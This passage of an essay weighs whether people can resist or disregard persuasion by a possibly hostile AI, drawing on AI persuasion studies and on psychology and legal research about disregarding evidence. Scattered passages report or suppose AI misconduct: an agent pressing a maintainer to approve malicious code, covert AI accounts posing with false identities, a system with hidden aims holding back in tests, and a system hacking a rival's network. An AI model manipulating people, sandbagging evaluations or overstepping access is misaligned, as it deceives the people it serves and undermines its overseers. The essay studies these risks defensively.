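Experiments during real elections gave similar results. A study published in *Nature* in 2025 randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI system that supported a leading candidate in their national election. According to Tadepalli, the effects on voters were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Simon reports that relevant facts and evidence again seemed to account for most of the persuasion. But advertisements move voters very little, so an effect several times as large can still leave nearly everybody voting as they had intended.

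### Little sign of it in the world

Tadepalli looked for the influence of AI systems in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Yet that influence should be visible by now if these systems can out-argue champion debaters and any campaign or intelligence agency can use them.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If the ads had produced a late swing, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead. Some campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand contacted.

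Tadepalli also looked at foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The advertising evidence is weaker than it looks. AI-generated advertisements are broadcasts, whereas the striking experimental results come from conversations. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows what the result would have been without the advertisements. OpenAI began publishing its reports in 2024, when AI systems were only about as persuasive as ordinary people, according to the meta-analysis. It can also report only the operations it catches.

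The text-message figure is the closest real-world counterpart to the experiments, and it is compatible with their results. If 1.7% of the voters contacted reply to a chatbot, and it moves all of them by the full 13 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted is 0.017 × 13, or about a fifth of a point. The chatbot could therefore be as persuasive as the experiments suggest and still have no noticeable effect on the election result.

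Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably spent on getting people to read it.

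These doubts are less reassuring for the engineer than for a democracy, because they concern people who ignore the message, and she is deciding whether to read it. Once she opens the file and spends an afternoon on it, she is in much the same position as the volunteers in the experiments. The missing effects in elections are little evidence of what happens to people who do listen.

A second difference is that volunteers may be easier to persuade than the public. Tadepalli suspects that people who sign up for a study and are willing to discuss a topic at length don't hold their views on it very strongly. They also tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. An engineer who is responsible for the grid and suspicious of the author should be harder to persuade, though none of these experiments measured how much harder.

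Linch weighs the laboratory results against the lack of visible effects and ranks current AI systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader, with moderate uncertainty. The estimate seems reasonable given Linch's wide definition of persuasion, which covers far more than winning a text conversation. The experiments are a better guide to the narrower question of how well AI systems persuade someone who sits down and reads their arguments, and in those experiments the systems were more persuasive than the professionals.

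### Cases outside the experiments

The best evidence of AI persuasion among people who had not signed up for a study comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts there, in an experiment that critics thought should never have happened. Linch reports that the accounts, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. OpenAI had earlier paid contractors to rate arguments that the same model wrote in the style of that forum, and they placed it at only about the 78th percentile.

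The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the live experiment more realistic because of this, since anyone using AI to do serious harm would also ignore a university's ethics rules. The lies may account for part of the gap between the two percentiles, since the contractors were rating arguments, not life stories. But the forum's users had come to have their views challenged, so the attention problem hardly arose.

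Since 2025, news reports have described people who developed delusions over weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot. In such cases the person usually brings the beginnings of the idea, and the system agrees with it and elaborates, without anyone having set it a goal. These reports can't establish how the person would have fared without the chatbot, but they illustrate why a 14-minute conversation is a poor model of what an AI adviser could do in a year. A handful of people who changed completely would also barely affect an average over thousands.

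Fraud can succeed without much argument. A criminal who uses an AI system to imitate a relative's voice or write a convincing letter from a bank relies on the victim's trust in the relative or the bank. This kind of persuasion is unusually easy to check, because a victim who called the relative or the bank on a known number would discover the deception. The maintainer whom an AI agent pressed to approve malicious code in 2026 could also check what he was being asked to approve, and he refused after inspecting it.

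### Stronger systems and crowded surroundings

Some sceptics expect ordinary life to undo any effect AI systems have on people's opinions. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that persuasion is generally hard and seldom happens in isolation. Someone persuaded by an AI will probably also meet people who argue the opposite, and whatever led them to their original belief will continue to influence them. The decay in persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured fits this account well.

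*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that friends' objections would not protect people from much stronger AI systems, which could persuade the friends too. The essay notes that people have a poor record of abandoning a belief when the trusted or clever people around them all share it. Having several AI systems would not obviously help either, since an honest one may be unable to catch another's lies.

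Both descriptions could be right, but about different times. In 2026, most of the information a person encounters still comes from sources that no single AI system controls. The engineer can't assume this will stay true inside her own company.

### From a shifted opinion to a harmful step

None of the experiments shows that an AI system can convince a wary person to do something harmful. An average shift of 13 points is not enough to establish that.

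A modest shift in agreement ratings changes what people do only if they were already close to acting. If 13 points of agreement meant 13 points of probability, the engineer would go from 0.30 to 0.43 after reading the document and still decline the software, while an engineer who began at 0.40 would go to 0.53 and adopt it. The two scales need not match in this way.

An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. Every listener might move by 13 points, or one in five might move by 65 and the rest not at all. The engineer can tolerate a 13-point shift if she has allowed a margin for it. In the second case, she would have a one-in-five chance of changing her mind completely, and the company couldn't know beforehand whether she would.

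How much the listener stands to lose also matters. Most participants gave up nothing by agreeing, and the donors gave only pennies to a good cause. It is presumably harder to persuade people to sacrifice their own interests or break a rule they are paid to enforce, but it may not be harder to persuade them that a harmful step is prudent. Hackenburg and colleagues cite separate studies in which AI systems talked people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them, so AI systems can also persuade people of false claims.

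In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for things such as violent radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The study measured what the models would attempt, not how often they would succeed. A refusal is also weak evidence about a system with hidden aims, which could refuse the crude requests in a test and pursue its own purposes elsewhere.

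### What would settle it

The engineer needs to know how often people in her position adopt a sound proposal after an AI system has argued for it, and how often they adopt an unsound one. Researchers could measure both in a realistic simulation. They would recruit people who run grids, hospitals or payment systems, warn them that the speaker may be hostile, and give them proposals whose quality only the researchers know. An AI system would argue for both good and bad proposals over several weeks, using whatever it could learn about the listener. The participants' pay would depend on the simulated results. One comparison group would get the same proposals from human experts, and another would get them with no advocate.

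Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, try to persuade people who were answering quiz and forecasting questions for money. It was more persuasive than paid human persuaders, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones, and the quiz takers' earnings rose or fell as a result. The participants were ordinary people with a little money at stake, so the study doesn't show how a specialist who had been warned would respond.

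The larger experiment should report the number of harmful decisions as its main result, rather than the average opinion, because even rare failures matter when one mistake can black out a region. In the earlier case where unsound software would lose the company 100 units, the engineer could tolerate only about a one-in-forty chance of being swayed. Researchers would need about 120 participants, none of them swayed, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that. A limit of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 participants, more specialists than most industries could spare.

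The researchers would also have to get the AI system to try as hard as a hostile one would. A model trained to be honest may hold back in a test, and one with hidden aims may do so deliberately, so a low count could mean only that the system did not try its hardest.

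## Whether people can hear something and then disregard it

If the engineer could read the sixty pages and then judge the software as if she hadn't, she would have no reason to delete the file. She could repair the faulty relay and give the rest no weight. Recent experiments in which volunteers talked with AI systems don't show whether this is possible, because nobody asked the volunteers to ignore what they heard. American jurors, however, have often already heard a piece of evidence when the judge rules it inadmissible and tells them to disregard it. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether jurors can do this.

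In a typical experiment, several groups of mock jurors consider the same case. Some never hear the disputed evidence, some hear it and may use it, and others hear it but are told to ignore it. If the instruction works, the jurors who receive it will reach the same verdicts as those who never heard the evidence.

### Jurors

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 comparisons from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and a judge's instruction to disregard it did not effectively remove its influence. According to *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), Steblay and colleagues concluded that such general instructions are inadequate.

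Individual studies disagree a good deal about whether jurors obey an instruction to disregard something they have heard. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) lists some in which the instruction did nothing, some in which jurors partly or wholly obeyed it, and some in which it backfired. In an early example of backfiring, thirty mock juries listened to a recorded trial about a car accident. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned the driver had no insurance, $37,000 when they learned he was insured, and $46,000 when they learned he was insured and the judge told them to disregard it. The experimenter thought the fuss had drawn jurors' attention to the insurance. With so few juries, the gap between $37,000 and $46,000 could also be chance.

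A later experiment suggests one reason for the disagreement. In 1997 Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave college students a summary of the trial of a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. The evidence against him was weak, but in some versions the police had also recorded him incriminating himself in a phone call to a friend.

| What the students read about the recording | Students who convicted |
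|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admits it | 79% |
| The judge excludes it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge excludes it because it is too hard to hear | 24% |

The students ignored the recording completely when the judge gave them a reason to think it worthless. When the only objection was that the police had broken the law, the recording still seemed to show that the man was guilty, and the instruction to disregard it removed less than half of its effect.

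If the engineer knew that the AI system was hostile, its document would be like the inaudible recording, and she might find it fairly easy to disregard. Experiments by Steven Fein and colleagues, also published in 1997, suggest this too. Incriminating information still influenced people who were merely instructed to ignore it, but it had less influence, or none, when they were suspicious of the motives of whoever had disclosed it. Kerri Pickel found in 1995, however, that jurors who heard a legal explanation for excluding evidence were worse at ignoring that evidence than jurors who heard no explanation. These results are compatible if people disregard evidence more easily when they have a reason to doubt it, which a point of law seldom gives them.

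The engineer is in an even harder position than Kassin and Sommers's students. A judge told them that the recording was useless, but she only suspects the writer, and the document may be written to calm her suspicion. She also has little other evidence. In a 1973 experiment by Stanley Sue and colleagues, an inadmissible recording biased jurors when the other evidence was weak but made no difference when that evidence was strong. A company with its own test results for the software would probably find it easier to disregard the sixty pages than one whose only other information is a guess of 0.30.

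The legal scholar Sklansky thinks lawyers are too pessimistic about instructions to disregard evidence, which he says probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. The experiments fit that description. An instruction that works imperfectly may be good enough for a trial with twelve jurors and plenty of other evidence, but not for one person deciding about a power grid.

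### Judges

Judges might do better than jurors because they have legal training and long practice at setting aside inadmissible information. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five judicial conferences, giving each several written cases to decide. In each case, some judges saw only the admissible facts, and others also saw something they had a legal duty to ignore.

In one case, a delivery company's truck had hit a schoolteacher, who lost his right arm, and the judges had to set the damages. Some of them knew what his lawyer had demanded in failed settlement talks, but the case materials reminded them that such talks are not admissible at trial. In another case, a film consultant claimed that a studio had promised him a producer's credit over breakfast. Some judges heard a recording in which he admitted to his own lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. The table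 shows the results. The confession figures are from Bauer (2011), in *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations*.

| What some judges had to ignore | What the judges decided | Judges who had not learned it | Judges who had learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settlement demand for $175,000 | Average damages | $1.40 million | $0.61 million |
| A settlement demand for $10 million | Average damages | $0.81 million | $2.21 million |
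| The consultant's privileged admission | Found for the consultant | 56% | 29% |
| A confession the police obtained improperly | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The averages exaggerate the effect of the settlement demands because a few very large awards pull them up. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. Both shifts were still statistically reliable on a test that a few extreme awards can't distort. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*. People estimating an uncertain number start from whatever number is available and adjust too little.

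The 29% in the table comes from judges who had themselves ruled that the consultant's conversation was privileged. Of the twelve judges who ordered that the studio's lawyers be given the recording, 25% found for the consultant. Judges who had excluded the recording therefore found for the consultant about as often as judges who had let it in. Several judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case, and one drew an extra tick-box for that answer. They did not trust themselves to disregard what they had heard.

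The judges also failed to disregard an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. They succeeded in two cases. They disregarded the confession, which the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer, and they disregarded what a search had found when deciding whether the police had had good enough grounds for it.

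Wistrich and colleagues observe that both successes directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may be more willing to ignore evidence for the sake of a right they care about, or they may have had more practice, since criminal courts routinely rule on searches and confessions. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The confession result is also less firm than it looks. Only about a hundred judges, all from one Arizona county, decided that case, and with about fifty in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points.

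Jurors have done worse than judges at disregarding what a search found. In a study by the political scientist Jonathan Casper, jurors decided whether to punish police officers for an illegal search, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). They awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when the search had uncovered wrongdoing, and more than 65% of the time when it had found nothing or they did not know the result. The judges faced a different question, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the one earlier experiment on judges, by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos, inadmissible evidence about a defendant's later safety measures influenced judges about as much as it influenced members of the public.

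Professional skill therefore seems to help people disregard the particular kinds of information they have learned to handle, but not information in general. The engineer may be very good at ignoring a faulty meter reading, but she can infer little from that about how well she would ignore a brilliant essay on blackouts.

In most of these cases, though, the information that the judges failed to ignore was true and relevant, so using it broke a rule but wasn't bad reasoning. A judge who had heard the consultant admit that he never asked for the credit was probably right to think the consultant had no case. The engineer needs to ignore a document because it may mislead her, so experiments in which people learn that something they believed was false are more relevant to her.

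### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Jonathan Golding and Jerry Hauselt tested in 1994 whether people can disregard something they have heard. Students who thought they were in a study of creativity heard another participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, say something unpleasant about a teaching assistant. Later they rated how nice she was, from 1 to 10. Students who had heard nothing bad gave her 9.33 on average, and students who had heard the remark gave her 6.58. When the speaker took the remark back by saying "I probably shouldn't have told you those things", the average was barely higher, at 6.71. When the speaker explained that the remark had been about somebody else, the average rose to 8.09.

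A plain correction repaired a little over half of the damage, even though the students had no reason left to think badly of the teaching assistant and did not have to disregard anything true.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, also from 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one stated that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, such as the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. It was weaker when the correction came with another explanation of the fire, such as arson. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 later studies and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation.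 Corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came late.

A company that has relied on an AI adviser for a year could face all of those obstacles. Johnson and Seifert's result also suggests that the engineer will find it easier to disregard the document's account of last winter's blackouts if someone gives her a better one.

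People also keep conclusions about themselves after the evidence for them is withdrawn. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some students they had done very well and others they had done badly, then revealed that the scores meant nothing. Students given good scores still expected to do well at a real version of the task, and those given bad scores still expected to do poorly. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*. One student had put her success down to enjoying the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself, and she still had that reason to think she was good at the task after learning that her score was meaningless.

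People have trouble disregarding what they know even when they are paid to do so. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber showed some people how much certain companies had really earned, then paid them to accurately predict what less informed people had forecast. Their predictions leaned towards the true figures, so they earned less. Trading with one another in a market reduced the error by about half. This difficulty in setting aside what one knows to judge as a less informed person would is called the *curse of knowledge*.

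### Why disregarding is difficult

Wistrich and colleagues group the explanations under three headings, and each bears on the engineer differently.

People may not want to ignore the information. Jurors sometimes use excluded evidence because they want to convict someone they think is guilty, and some people resist an instruction because it restricts their freedom. This should matter least to the engineer, since she chose the policy herself, though a persuader could try to talk her out of it.

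Trying not to think of something can also bring it to mind. Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear, and the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. Anyone who suppresses a thought has to keep checking that it is absent, and the checking brings it back. The engineer can partly avoid this problem because she can keep thinking about the document as long as she stops relying on it.

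The explanation that should worry the engineer most is that new information changes how people understand everything that comes after it. In a classic study, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson gave people a baffling paragraph about arranging things into groups, not doing too many at once and the cost of mistakes. Its title was "washing clothes", and once people know the title, they can't go back to finding the paragraph baffling. Solomon Asch had earlier described a person to his subjects as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, in that order or in reverse. Those who heard "intelligent" first took the impulsiveness as a good sign, while those who heard "envious" first took it as a bad one. If the sixty pages persuade the engineer that her operators are the main cause of blackouts, she will read next month's incident reports with that in mind. She could then set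 the document aside and still believe its conclusion, because the incident reports would seem to support it.

She would also have trouble working out how much to correct, because people have poor access to the processes that form their judgements. Suppose she finishes the document with a probability of 0.60 and suspects that some of the rise from 0.30 is undeserved. If she takes off 0.05, she adopts the software, and if she takes off 0.15, she declines. She can't tell by introspection which is right. She might also correct too much. Sommers and Kassin found in 2001 that mock jurors who enjoy thinking hard were especially likely to do this, and became more favourable to the defendant than jurors who had never heard the evidence. An engineer who overcorrected would reject sound proposals because they came with good arguments.

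She could avoid relying on introspection by doing the calculation on paper. Before reading, she writes down 0.30 for the software, 0.5 for the speaker's honesty, and how often an honest or a hostile system would produce a strong argument. Afterwards she uses the resulting 0.39, whatever she feels. This helps only if she doesn't change the figures after reading the document.

Wistrich and colleagues conclude that attempts to ignore information are more likely to succeed under four conditions:

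- **The decision doesn't depend on it.** This holds if the engineer has good tests of her own, and fails if the document is her main source about the software.
- **It isn't vivid or emotional.** The writer controls this, and a system that wanted to make the document hard to forget could describe a hospital losing power.
- **The person isn't mentally overloaded.** Sixty technical pages, read between other duties, would overload most people.
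- **Something has destroyed its credibility, or at least thrown doubt on it.** Wistrich and colleagues call this the most important condition. The engineer starts with a doubt, and a capable persuader will try to remove it.

Discussing the case with others might also help, but the findings are mixed. In two studies, mock jurors were better at ignoring inadmissible evidence after deliberating, but in a third, deliberation increased the evidence's effect.

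### Warnings beforehand

All these people learned what to ignore only after they had heard it, but the engineer has the advantage of a warning before she opens the file. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which people were told that somebody was about to argue against their views.

Across 17 comparisons, a warning reduced the effect of the message by 0.38 standard deviations, so the average warned listener ended up less persuaded than about 65% of the unwarned ones. Seven of the studies also included people who had received neither warning nor message. In those studies, warned listeners still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than those people, though this figure is uncertain because the results varied so much. Combining the two figures, a warning seems, very roughly, to have removed two thirds of the effect.

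Warnings helped most when the topic mattered to the listener. Six experiments varied this, for instance by telling students that a new examination rule would apply either at once or years later. A warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic would affect people soon, and by almost nothing when it wouldn't. People seem to have used the warning to prepare objections, since the benefit disappeared when experimenters gave them an unrelated task between the warning and the message. The engineer cares a great deal about her grid, so a warning should help her if she takes time to think before she starts reading.

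A warning does not necessarily make a listener a better judge. Wood and Quinn think that warnings bias people's thoughts towards the views they already hold, and argument strength made no significant difference in their results. A warning protects a listener only to the extent that it matches the real danger. Suppose that reading the document would move an unwarned engineer from 0.30 to 0.63, and that a warning removes two thirds of the rise, leaving her at 0.41. If there is an even chance that the speaker is honest, this is close to the 0.39 that the evidence warrants. If the speaker is certainly honest, she should be at 0.63, and the warning makes her miss a proposal worth +2.6.

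Warning people that they will hear a persuasive message can change their views before they hear it. Across 20 studies, people who expected to hear an opposing argument moved towards it by 0.37 standard deviations on average. They moved by 0.71 when they expected an expert, and not at all when they expected someone like themselves. Wood and Quinn suggest that people give way early so that they won't feel gullible later. The shift vanished when the experimenters cancelled the message, and it reversed on subjects that people cared about. If a company tells staff that its AI system can out-argue anybody, some who don't care much about the subject may move towards the system's position before it has made an argument.

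Almost all of these experiments date from the 1960s to the 1990s and used short messages from human speakers. Newer work on AI systems has mostly tested the effect of labels saying who or what wrote a message. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. In the conversations Tomaino studied, people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less.

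These findings don't contradict Wood and Quinn's, because an AI label isn't a warning that the writer is trying to change your mind. Readers may take it as a sign of neutrality. A notice on the engineer's file should therefore tell her that the system may be hostile and what it might want from her, since "AI-generated" alone would probably do little.

### Setting aside an argument

Most experiments on disregarding information used facts or supposed facts, such as a telephone call, a sum of money or paint in a cupboard. The forewarning studies are the main exception because they used arguments. But they tested how well people resist arguments when warned beforehand, so they don't show whether people can disregard an argument that has already convinced them.

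A listener usually accepts a fact on somebody's word, so she has a reason to drop it when she stops trusting that person. An argument may instead connect things she already knows. Suppose the engineer reads on page twelve that three of last winter's faults happened during the same manual switching procedure, and her own records confirm it. If she then learns that the author is hostile, the connection is still there, just as the paragraph about washing clothes would still make sense if the person who supplied the title turned out to be a liar.

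She shouldn't try to forget the connection either, because it is true. But she has to allow for whatever the author left out, such as twenty other occasions when the same procedure prevented a fault. This requires her to imagine evidence she hasn't been shown. The experiments with jurors hardly test that skill, which is different from disregarding evidence.

Arguments have an advantage over facts because the listener can inspect them. If the engineer finds a mistake on page thirty, she will stop finding the document credible, and people are best at disregarding what they no longer find credible. This protects her against an ordinary salesman, but if the writer knows which mistakes she tends to miss, she may find nothing, or only a small error planted to make her feel she has read the rest carefully.

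Time can also work against her. People sometimes become more persuaded by a message from an untrustworthy source as the weeks pass, because they remember what it said better than why they doubted it. This *sleeper effect* tends to be stronger in people who thought hard about the message and learned only afterwards that the source was suspect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of conversations with AI systems faded, which suggests that most opinions drift back instead, but their participants had no particular reason to distrust the AI and so had no doubts to forget. If the company makes the engineer wait thirty days before she decides, she should keep a note of her suspicions with the document and reread the note before anything else.

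## Rules of evidence as a precedent for not hearing

Courts usually try to keep jurors from hearing certain evidence, even when it is relevant and true. A judge has to tell jurors to disregard something only when that safeguard has failed. Lawyers have argued for centuries about the reasons for excluding evidence, so the law is a natural place to look for a precedent for deleting sixty pages unread.

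The American federal rules are a convenient example because the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) includes the drafting committee's explanation of each rule. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable, so its likelihood ratio must differ from 1. Under Rule 402, a court admits relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule forbids it. The exceptions serve different purposes, and only some help jurors reach the right answer.

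### Evidence that jurors may overvalue

Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence when its value as proof is much smaller than the danger that it will mislead, confuse or unfairly prejudice the jury. The advisory committee defined unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. If the danger and the value are about equal, the jury hears the evidence. The committee also wanted the judge to consider whether an instruction to the jury would reduce the danger enough, and whether the same point could be proved another way. The engineer could ask that last question about the document, since she loses less by deleting it if she could learn the same things from her own tests.

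Under Rule 404, a prosecutor generally can't use a defendant's bad character or earlier crimes to argue that he probably acted the same way this time. *A New Baseline for Character Evidence* (2023) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *Michelson v. United States* (1948). Courts reject such evidence because it is said "to weigh too much with the jury and to so overpersuade them" that they prejudge the defendant, not because it is irrelevant. The rule's advisory committee also quotes a California law commission, which worried that jurors would punish a bad man for his character, whatever he had done on this occasion. Such jurors might judge the probability of guilt correctly and still convict for the wrong reason.

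By contrast, Rule 406 lets jurors hear about habits, such as always going down a particular staircase two steps at a time. A habit predicts what somebody did on a given day much better than a general trait does, so jurors are usually right to give it a lot of weight.

In 1977 the legal scholar Richard Lempert described this problem in terms of likelihood ratios. Evidence can mislead when jurors are likely to misjudge its ratio. Suppose that the other evidence in a case leaves a juror at even odds, and that an earlier conviction is twice as probable if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Hearing about the conviction should raise the juror's probability of guilt from 50% to 67%. If the juror treats the ratio as 6 instead of 2, the probability rises to 86%. A juror who requires 80% to convict would then convict, but would have acquitted after weighing the evidence correctly or never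 hearing it.

| Probability of guilt from the other evidence | With the conviction, used correctly | With the conviction, overvalued | Conviction excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46%, acquit | 72%, acquit | 30%, acquit |
| 50% | 67%, acquit | 86%, convict | 50%, acquit |
| 75% | 86%, convict | 95%, convict | 75%, acquit |
| 85% | 92%, convict | 97%, convict | 85%, convict |

Exclusion is sometimes the worse choice. If the other evidence warrants 75% confidence in guilt, the earlier conviction should be enough to justify convicting, and a jury that never hears of it will acquit when its own standard calls for conviction. With these figures, exclusion prevents a mistake when the other evidence warrants between 40% and 67% confidence, and causes one between 67% and 80%.

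The engineer faces the same kind of choice. If the AI is as likely to be honest as not and its argument sways her, she adopts software that she would have declined had she read the argument correctly or not read it at all. If her own tests had already brought her close to adopting the software, she would lose more by deleting the file unread.

Rule 404 also has a large gap. Prosecutors may use earlier crimes to show something other than character, such as motive, planning or knowledge. According to *Character Assassination*, many federal appeals circuits treat this as a rule of "inclusion" and admit earlier bad acts freely. A good lawyer can often find such a purpose for the evidence, and the jurors who hear it may still draw the forbidden conclusion. A company's rule against discussing control of the switching with an AI system would have the same gap.

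### Evidence that nobody can test

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party wants to use as proof that it is true. Suppose a witness says her neighbour told her that he saw the defendant run from the shop. If the neighbour isn't in court, the defendant's lawyer can't ask him how far away he was standing or whether he has a grudge. Federal courts therefore exclude his statement unless an exception applies. The exceptions mostly cover statements that people had little opportunity or reason to invent, such as routine business records or words shouted in the shock of an accident.

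This resembles the policy of accepting only what one can check, with cross-examination as the check. Unlike the absent neighbour, the AI system can answer questions. But a lawyer catches out a lying witness by knowing things the witness didn't expect him to know, and a system far more capable than the engineer would be hard to catch out this way. Courts also commonly keep witnesses out of the room while others testify, so that they can't adjust their stories. The engineer could similarly question copies of the system separately. Contradictions between their answers would be informative, though agreement between copies with the same aims would prove little.

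### Evidence excluded for the sake of conduct outside court

Some rules of evidence make verdicts less accurate in order to serve another purpose. When the police search a house illegally and find a gun, the gun is as good as evidence as it would have been with a warrant. American courts often exclude it anyway, so that the police have less to gain from illegal searches.

Rule 407 keeps out evidence that a defendant made repairs after an accident when the other side offers it to prove fault. The committee gave two reasons. The first is that repairs are weak evidence of fault, and here the committee quotes the nineteenth-century English judge Baron Bramwell, who denied that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second, which it found more impressive, is that owners might leave a dangerous staircase alone if fixing it could lose them the lawsuit.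 Rule 408 protects settlement offers because people would otherwise be afraid to make them, and privilege protects what clients tell their lawyers because clients would otherwise tell them less.

None of these reasons depends on jurors reasoning badly, so they would apply equally to a calibrated listener. They resemble the earlier case for ignoring threats. Suppose the AI system broke into a rival company's network and copied its fault records, which are accurate and useful. The company might refuse to look at them so that the system would gain nothing by breaking in again. As with threats, the refusal deters the system only if it knows about the policy. The system must also want the company to use the records, since a system that wanted them for itself would keep breaking in.

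### The person who hears so that others need not

Someone has to hear the evidence to decide whether the jury should hear it. In an American trial this is the judge, who normally considers disputed evidence while the jury is out of the room, so excluded evidence reaches one person instead of twelve.

This helps even if the judge is no better at resisting persuasion, because the judge isn't deciding whether the defendant is guilty. A judge who is completely convinced by a confession can still see that the police obtained it illegally. Without a jury, though, the same person often has to decide both questions. American courts then tend to relax the rule against prejudicial evidence because they presume that judges can put it in perspective. In the experiments on judges, they mostly failed to ignore what they had ruled out, which suggests that this presumption is too generous.

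The power company could have a colleague with no authority over the switching screen the sixty pages. He would pass on the page about the faulty relay and withhold the rest. The system might persuade him to pass on everything, but that would leave the engineer no worse off than without him, unless she became less wary because he had already screened the pages. Jurors seem to do this. In experiments that N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks published in 2009, people found the same expert evidence more persuasive when they encountered it in a courtroom, apparently because they assumed a judge had screened it.

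The colleague would also need to know much of what the engineer knows. Suppose he removes a passage about staff shortages at one substation because he thinks it is there to frighten her. He doesn't know that she has just read a report of unexplained faults at the same substation, and that she could have worked out the cause from the two facts together. Evidence often matters for a question that the person removing it wasn't thinking about. Judges face this problem less often, since the lawyers on both sides can explain in the jury's absence what a piece of evidence is for.

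### Experts who know more than the court

Courts face a problem like the engineer's whenever an expert testifies. Jurors need the expert because they don't understand the subject, and for the same reason they can't tell whether he is right. Each side also chooses and pays its own experts.

The leading American case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and found none showing that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier studies. The trial court rejected their evidence under a 1923 test that required a method to be generally accepted by other scientists.

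The Supreme Court replaced that test with a broader one. The judge must decide whether the expert's reasoning is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and may consider the following:

- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and the expert has published it;
- how often the method gives wrong answers, and what standards control its use;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

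The judge is meant to examine the method and leave the conclusion to the jury. An expert's fluency and confidence don't count towards any of these tests. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony is probably reliable. The engineer could adopt the same default and disregard the system's case for the software until somebody shows that its method is sound.

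When the Bendectin case went back to the appeals court, the judges also asked whether the experts had formed their opinions through research they were already doing or in order to testify. They excluded the families' experts again. The question is useful when a speaker has a motive. The engineer could give more weight to studies of the software done before the AI system had any reason to recommend it, if she can be sure that the system was not involved in them.

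Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part in *Daubert*, doubted that the decision should oblige or authorise judges to become amateur scientists. In a 2001 survey of 400 state judges, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues found that most said the *Daubert* criteria were useful, but only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability or error rates. An error rate is also informative only if the expert's future mistakes will resemble past ones, and a hostile system's good record doesn't guarantee that.

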